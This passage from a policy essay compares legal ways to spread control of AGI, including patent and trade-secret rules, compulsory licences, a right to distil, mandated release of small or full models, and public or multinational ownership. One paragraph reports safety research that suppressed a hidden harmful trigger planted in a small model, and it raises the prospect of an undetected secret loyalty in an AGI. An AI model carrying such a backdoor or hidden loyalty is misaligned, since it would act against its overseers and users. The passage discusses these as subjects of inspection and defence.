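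Article 27 of the TRIPS Agreement requires WTO members to offer patents in all fields of technology without discriminating between them. A law that denied patents only to AGI would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Its supporters could cite a 2000 ruling on Canadian drug patents, in which a WTO panel accepted that a country may have good reasons to treat some kinds of product differently. Members may also refuse patents to protect public order or human life, but only for inventions whose commercial use they need to prevent. A government could hardly rely on that exception while its own companies were selling access to AGI.

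TRIPS requires members to protect computer programs by copyright, whether in source or object code, but does not mention model weights. Article 39 also requires them to protect valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If American courts stopped hearing trade secret cases about AGI, a country whose developers had lost secrets to American rivals could complain to the WTO.

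The agreement leaves more room for compulsory patent licences. Under Article 31, anyone seeking one must normally first ask the patent owner for a licence on reasonable terms, though governments can waive this step in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. The owner must receive adequate payment.

Article 73 lets a member do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The US government might argue that a race with China to build AGI was such an emergency, but its view would not be final. In a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, a WTO panel held in 2020 that it could check whether there was an emergency and whether the country's actions had a plausible connection to it.

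WTO members can also waive their own rules, but the process is slow. India and South Africa proposed a broad waiver for COVID-19 products in October 2020, and members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower measure for vaccine patents. If a negotiation over AI took as long, a developer with a four-month lead would have used or lost that lead long before the negotiation ended.

### Compulsory licences and government use

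A compulsory licence would leave Ostler's rights in place but end its power to refuse a licence. The US government already has a power like this for its own purposes. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, it can use any patented invention without the owner's permission, or authorise a contractor to do so on its behalf. The owner can sue the government for reasonable compensation but can't stop the work. A similar rule covers copyright. The power applies to every technology, so nobody would have to decide whether a system was an AGI.

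The army could therefore hire Tanner, Ostler's smaller competitor, to train a military model with Ostler's patented method. Tanner could not use the method for a model it sold to hospitals, because section 1498 covers only work for the government. The section also doesn't give anyone a right to Ostler's trade secrets. Using it would increase the state's control over AI without helping other companies compete.

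A broader law could let any developer use patents on AGI for a fixed share of revenue. It might take effect when a court or regulator found that the owner dominated the market and had refused to license on fair terms. Licences have helped most when newcomers could build products and reach customers without the patent owner's cooperation. With AGI, newcomers would also need methods that Ostler had never put in a patent.

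A regulator could require Ostler to teach those methods to, say, four competitors, which would pay royalties and sign confidentiality agreements. Ostler would then have less reason to claim that the government had destroyed its secrets, and nobody would need to publish the weights. But Ostler's engineers could leave out important settings, and the regulator would have trouble proving it. The regulator would also have to choose the four competitors, which would then share Ostler's interest in keeping out a fifth.

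Competitors would still need computing power. Nobel and colleagues discuss rules that would make dominant suppliers offer it to them on fair terms, or stop one company from operating at several levels of the industry. For example, Ostler might have to sell its data centres, or rent space in them to Tanner at the price its own staff paid. Regulators would have to monitor such rentals closely, and separating the businesses could make them less efficient. Nvidia's CUDA software is a further barrier because it ties developers to Nvidia's chips.

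A ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, could spread knowledge without changing IP law. Critics of the agreements point to Silicon Valley, which has flourished in a state that doesn't enforce them. Defenders reply that companies may train their staff less if competitors can hire those staff away. Researchers who moved would still have to respect their old employer's trade secrets, but they could use their general skills.

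### Pools, pledges and licences with safety conditions

Patent owners can also voluntarily give up some control. Numenta, an AI research company, has pledged not to enforce its patents on the work behind an open-source system called Monty. *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a post on the project's discussion site, presents this as a defence against centralised control. The pledge removes Numenta's patents as an obstacle for people who build on Monty, but it doesn't require other companies to share their methods.

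Developers could pool their patents and share them only with companies that accepted safety conditions, such as outside testing before each release. A member that broke the rules could lose its licence. The pool would have little power over a developer that didn't need the patents. OpenAI became a leading developer despite Google's many patents.

A more aggressive plan is to buy or file patents on important AI methods and sue anyone who uses them, to slow dangerous research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, who works on AI and holds some software patents, argued that this would be hard because developers can often alter a method enough to avoid a patent, and the owner may never find out that a company used the method in private. Filing a patent could also backfire, because the application would reveal the method to governments willing to ignore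 the patent.

Other safety conditions depend on licences for model weights. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested that the government could review a model's licence before the developer released the weights. Meta had already told the agency that its licence for Llama 2 prohibited certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley warn in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that policymakers should not assume courts would enforce such terms. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the developer may have nothing to license.

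Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit particular harmful uses of AI. Such a law also binds people who never accepted the licence, including anyone who received the weights from a friend. It would also make it easier to deny copyright in weights, because safety rules would no longer depend on an owner to enforce them.

### Putting AGI's output in the public domain

US law already lets anyone copy purely machine-made text and pictures, and it requires a human inventor for every patent. People who want everyone to own what AGI produces would mainly have to stop companies from getting around these rules. In the 2020s, the patent office generally accepts an applicant's signed statement about who invented something. A stricter law could make applicants disclose what an AI contributed to each claim, reduce protection as that contribution increases, and let anyone use an invention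 that no person conceived.

The work-made-for-hire doctrine, which companies might also invoke by treating an AI as an employee, determines who owns a copyright. It probably cannot create copyright in a work that has no human author. Congress could extend copyright to machine-made works, but the appeals court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* left open whether the "Authors and Inventors" whose work the Constitution lets Congress protect must be human.

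The low cost of machine-made works weakens the case for protecting them. A Lawfare article estimates that generating one more poem with AI costs about one cent. In *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?*, Gabison considers giving the rights to the machine, its creator, its owner or its operator, and finds legal problems with all four. In a comment to WIPO, Ersoy proposed treating AI output as the result of humanity's joint progress and putting it in the public domain.

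There is also a moral argument based on John Locke's 1689 claim that people own what they make because they own their labour. Gopal Sreenivasan develops this into a theory in which the right belongs to the maker. Ostler's engineers worked on its first model, so Ostler has some claim to it, even if part of the value came from other people's writing. But if that model designs a better one, which designs another, the human share of the work shrinks. By the tenth generation, Ostler might have contributed nothing except the machines. On this view, it would have no better claim to the result than a landowner has to a rise in the land's value that came from the neighbours' work.

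This reasoning would also threaten much ordinary property. A farmer owns a calf even though the cow did most of the work, and an investor can own a factory without working in it. Ostler could say that it had paid for all the chips and electricity. The Lockean argument may show that labour can't justify Ostler's ownership, but the need to encourage investment still could. It also doesn't follow that the public becomes the owner, because if whoever makes a thing owns it, the tenth model might belong to the ninth.

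Another argument extends the economist Henry George's claim in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that landlords collect rent for something no human effort can produce. AGI also depends on things its developers did not make, including centuries of writing, publicly funded research and the electricity grid. On this view, a government might tax income from AI at a rate that rises as machines do more of the work, reaching 100% for output that no person helped make. It would then pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

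The comparison with land is imperfect because competitors can train another model on the same books as Ostler, whereas nobody can make more land. Ostler's advantages are its hardware, its secrets and its lead, and a fair tax would have to distinguish the extra profit these bring from an ordinary return on investment. The 100% rate also could not apply to all revenue, because that would leave nothing to pay for Ostler's electricity.

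A tax could support workers displaced by AGI, which public-domain rules alone would not do. The LessWrong post *Malthusian competition not as bad as it seems* claims that private ownership of AGI brings no particular safety benefit over market competition. One commenter replied with the example of a worker who can turn a unit of raw material into one paperclip or two staples an hour, while an open-source AI can make three of either from the same unit. Anyone may build the AI, but nobody will hire the worker, who starves without financial support. The post suggests charging AGIs for any action that uses up part of humanity's future, which it compares to a land value tax.

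Putting an AGI's output in the public domain would help most against a company that used a short lead in AI to collect patents in other industries. Competitors could copy the products that Ostler's AGI had designed, but they would not get the AGI itself or the processes that Ostler kept secret.

### A right to distil

Willison (2026), a blogger on programming and AI, quotes a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson wants Congress to declare that collecting data for training is fair use and to bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He argues that distillation is almost impossible to stop because it only requires sending questions to a model, and that the change would help developers of new models build on what the leading developers had learned.

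The fair-use declaration would change copyright law by protecting developers from lawsuits over training data, while the bar on anti-distillation terms would only remove a contractual right. The bar would need no definition of AGI, because it would apply whenever a developer sold access to a model. Tanner could train a competing model on Ostler's answers without breaking its contract. H.R. 8283 would do nearly the opposite for foreign companies by letting the government punish some of them for violating such terms.

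The economic objection is that Tanner would avoid much of the development cost and could then undercut Ostler. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) also examines how the original developer could deter copying by threatening to distil its own model. Suppose Tanner could copy Ostler's model for $20 million and expects to earn $50 million from the copy. If Ostler sold a cheap small version itself, Tanner might earn only $15 million, so a believable threat to do this would keep Tanner from copying. But a cheap version could take customers from Ostler's main model, so Tanner might doubt that Ostler would carry out the threat.

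Technical barriers would also remain. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a system that alters the reasoning a model shows to users, so that the reasoning stays useful to them but works less well as training material. Ostler could show the original reasoning to trusted customers and the altered version to everyone else. If the law only made the ban on distillation unenforceable, Ostler could also close Tanner's account or charge more for large numbers of questions. Tanner would need a further rule requiring Ostler to serve competitors on ordinary terms, and Ostler might respond by not selling its best model to anyone.

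A distiller can copy a model's skill without its refusals, so a right to distil could spread dangerous abilities. The added danger depends on what distillers could do without that right. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find this out before restricting models further. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that distillation is also an ordinary research technique, and that the phrase "distillation attacks" risks associating all of it with fraud and hacking. A narrower right could protect distillation through honestly opened accounts while leaving false identities and hacking illegal.

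### Required release of small models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who releases a frontier model should also have to publish a small one based on it, which would be less dangerous than publishing the complete model. The developer would train the small model on the same data, distil the large model into it, and release its weights under a permissive licence one to three months after the large model came out. Companies that refused could face fines or a temporary ban on new releases.

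The small model could have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the large one. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, that would be 14 billion to 140 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues estimated that a model with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759 to produce and host, including about $70,000 for the initial training. That was roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. A developer as large as Moonshot would need a bigger small model to comply, so it would spend more, though probably still little compared with the cost of its main model.

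The main benefit would be safety research by outsiders. Upadhyay and colleagues cite, among other experiments, one that a co-author helped carry out. Researchers took a model with half a billion parameters and a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and found an adjustment that suppressed the behaviour. When they transferred the adjustment to two larger models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5% of the time.

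This is promising, but the largest model in that test had only 3 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many. The researchers also knew what behaviour they wanted to remove. An inspector looking for a secret loyalty in Ostler's AGI would not know the trigger, and the loyalty might not have carried over to the small model.

Upadhyay and colleagues expect small models to take little revenue from large ones, and cite Meta's report that it lost no measurable revenue from its commercial model service after releasing Llama. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so its experience is weak evidence for a company that depends on selling access to its model. The proposed size limit may not protect revenue for long either, because the limit rises with the size of the main model. If Ostler built a model with 20 trillion parameters, the small version could have up to a trillion.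 The developer would also have to publish its training scripts or equivalent documentation, which could reveal trade secrets and lead to a claim for compensation.

The proposal would work better for inspecting companies than for limiting their power, because Ostler would keep its full model. Ostler could also avoid the duty by never releasing its best model to the public. The duty would have to begin when training ended to cover an AGI that a company used only internally.

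### Required release of full weights

A law that required Ostler to publish all its weights would do far more to end its exclusivity. Anyone with enough hardware could run the model, adapt it or build a business on it without needing to distil it. No legislature appears close to passing such a law, so its details are again a reconstruction. It might require publication a fixed time after training, perhaps six months, to give developers some chance to earn back their costs.

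The time limit would not make release safe, because Ostler could not recall the copies if a tester found a dangerous ability in the seventh month. NTIA discussed a more cautious scheme in which a developer would gradually widen access as it learned about the risks. An independent body could stop the process if a test went badly. But an official who can withhold access has power over who gets AGI, and the last stage would be as irreversible as immediate publication.

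Nobel and colleagues note that opening the weights achieves little if a handful of companies still control the computing power. The risks of ordering a release without also providing access to computers would therefore outweigh the benefits, because criminals might need only one copy to do harm, while competitors would need thousands to resist Ostler.

Regular releases could also discourage investment more than suspending patents would. Ostler would know that each new model would become available to its competitors, so it would spend less on models that took longer than six months to pay for themselves. It might also stop training models just before they met the legal definition of AGI and use many of these slightly weaker models together.

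### Public or multinational ownership

*Advocating for Public Ownership of Future AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AGI should belong to the public because developers train it on humanity's accumulated knowledge and private ownership could give a few people immense power. The essay does not explain how the public would acquire it. After readers voted the essay down, its author asked whether they preferred control by a few billionaires. One reader replied that the essay sounded as if ChatGPT had written it, and said they preferred democratic oversight to ownership.

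The US government could acquire an AGI by buying the developer or by taking its property and paying compensation. Either way, the government would own the weights, patents and data centres, and officials would decide who could use the system. They could offer access to every citizen or reserve the system for the army. This form of public ownership would replace a private monopoly with a state monopoly like the one Congress created over plutonium in 1946.

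A minority government stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profit that would otherwise go to private shareholders, but no direct control of the company. According to Evans (2026), Sam Altman has apparently suggested that OpenAI could give the US government such a stake. But a government that profits from one company has a reason to protect it, and might regulate it too gently or treat its competitors harshly.

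Multinational ownership could divide control of an AGI if the owners had to agree on how it was used. In one possible design, seven governments would own the system and each would hold part of the key needed to run it. Each new use would need approval from five of them, so no single government could order the AGI to attack the others. Engineers would have to prevent anyone from copying the weights or running them without the key, and the agreement would also have to cover the system's successors.

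A similar proposal for atomic energy failed. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country that led in AGI would also be tempted to keep its lead during negotiations, and other countries would have the same reason to distrust it. Even if some countries agreed to own AGI jointly, they might use it against those outside the agreement.

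### The proposals compared

The ratings below are rough judgements based mainly on US law. They assume that the AGI obeys whoever controls it.

| Proposal | Dispersal of control | Misuse risk | Incentive cost | Legal feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patents or copyright for AGI | Low, because secrecy and hardware still keep rivals out | Low, because the weights stay private | Low, because developers rely more on secrecy | Low, because it probably conflicts with TRIPS and needs a workable test for AGI |
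| No trade secret protection either | Uncertain, because methods could spread but developers would tighten security | High, because stolen weights would be easier to sell | High, because leads could become shorter | Low, because of TRIPS and possible claims for compensation |
| Government use under section 1498 | Low, because only the state and its contractors benefit | Low, because it releases no weights | Low, because the owner receives payment | High, because the power already exists |
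| Compulsory licences for rivals | Medium, because rivals with enough hardware could catch up | Medium, because more companies would have advanced methods | Medium, because royalties replace only part of the lost profit | Medium, because TRIPS allows patent licences but secrets are harder to share |
| Patent pools and safety licences | Low, because developers can stay outside the pool | Low, because they release nothing by themselves | Low, because owners choose to join | Mixed, because pools are lawful but conditions on weights may be unenforceable |
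| AGI's output in the public domain | Medium, because a lead in AI would bring fewer patents in other industries | Low, because the model itself stays private | Medium, because owners would lose some income from inventions | Medium, because it builds on present law but AI's contribution is easy to hide |
| Right to distil | Medium, because followers could copy abilities more cheaply | Medium, because copies may lack the original's refusals | Medium to high, because copiers could undercut the developer | Medium, because Congress could limit contract terms but developers could still refuse service |
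| Release of small models | Low, because outsiders could study the system but not match it | Low to medium, depending on the small model's abilities | Low, because the extra model costs little | Medium, because the required documents might reveal trade secrets |
| Release of full weights | Medium to high, because anyone with enough hardware could compete | Very high, because nobody can recall the copies | High, because each model soon becomes free | Low, because the government might owe enormous compensation |
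| Ownership by one government | Low, because it creates a state monopoly | Low, if the government keeps the weights secure | Uncertain, because public money could replace private investment | Medium, because the government can buy property but the price could be very high |
| Ownership by several governments | Medium, because no owner could act alone | Low to medium, because more people would have access to the system | Uncertain, because it depends on continued public funding | Low, because rival governments would have to agree and trust the controls |
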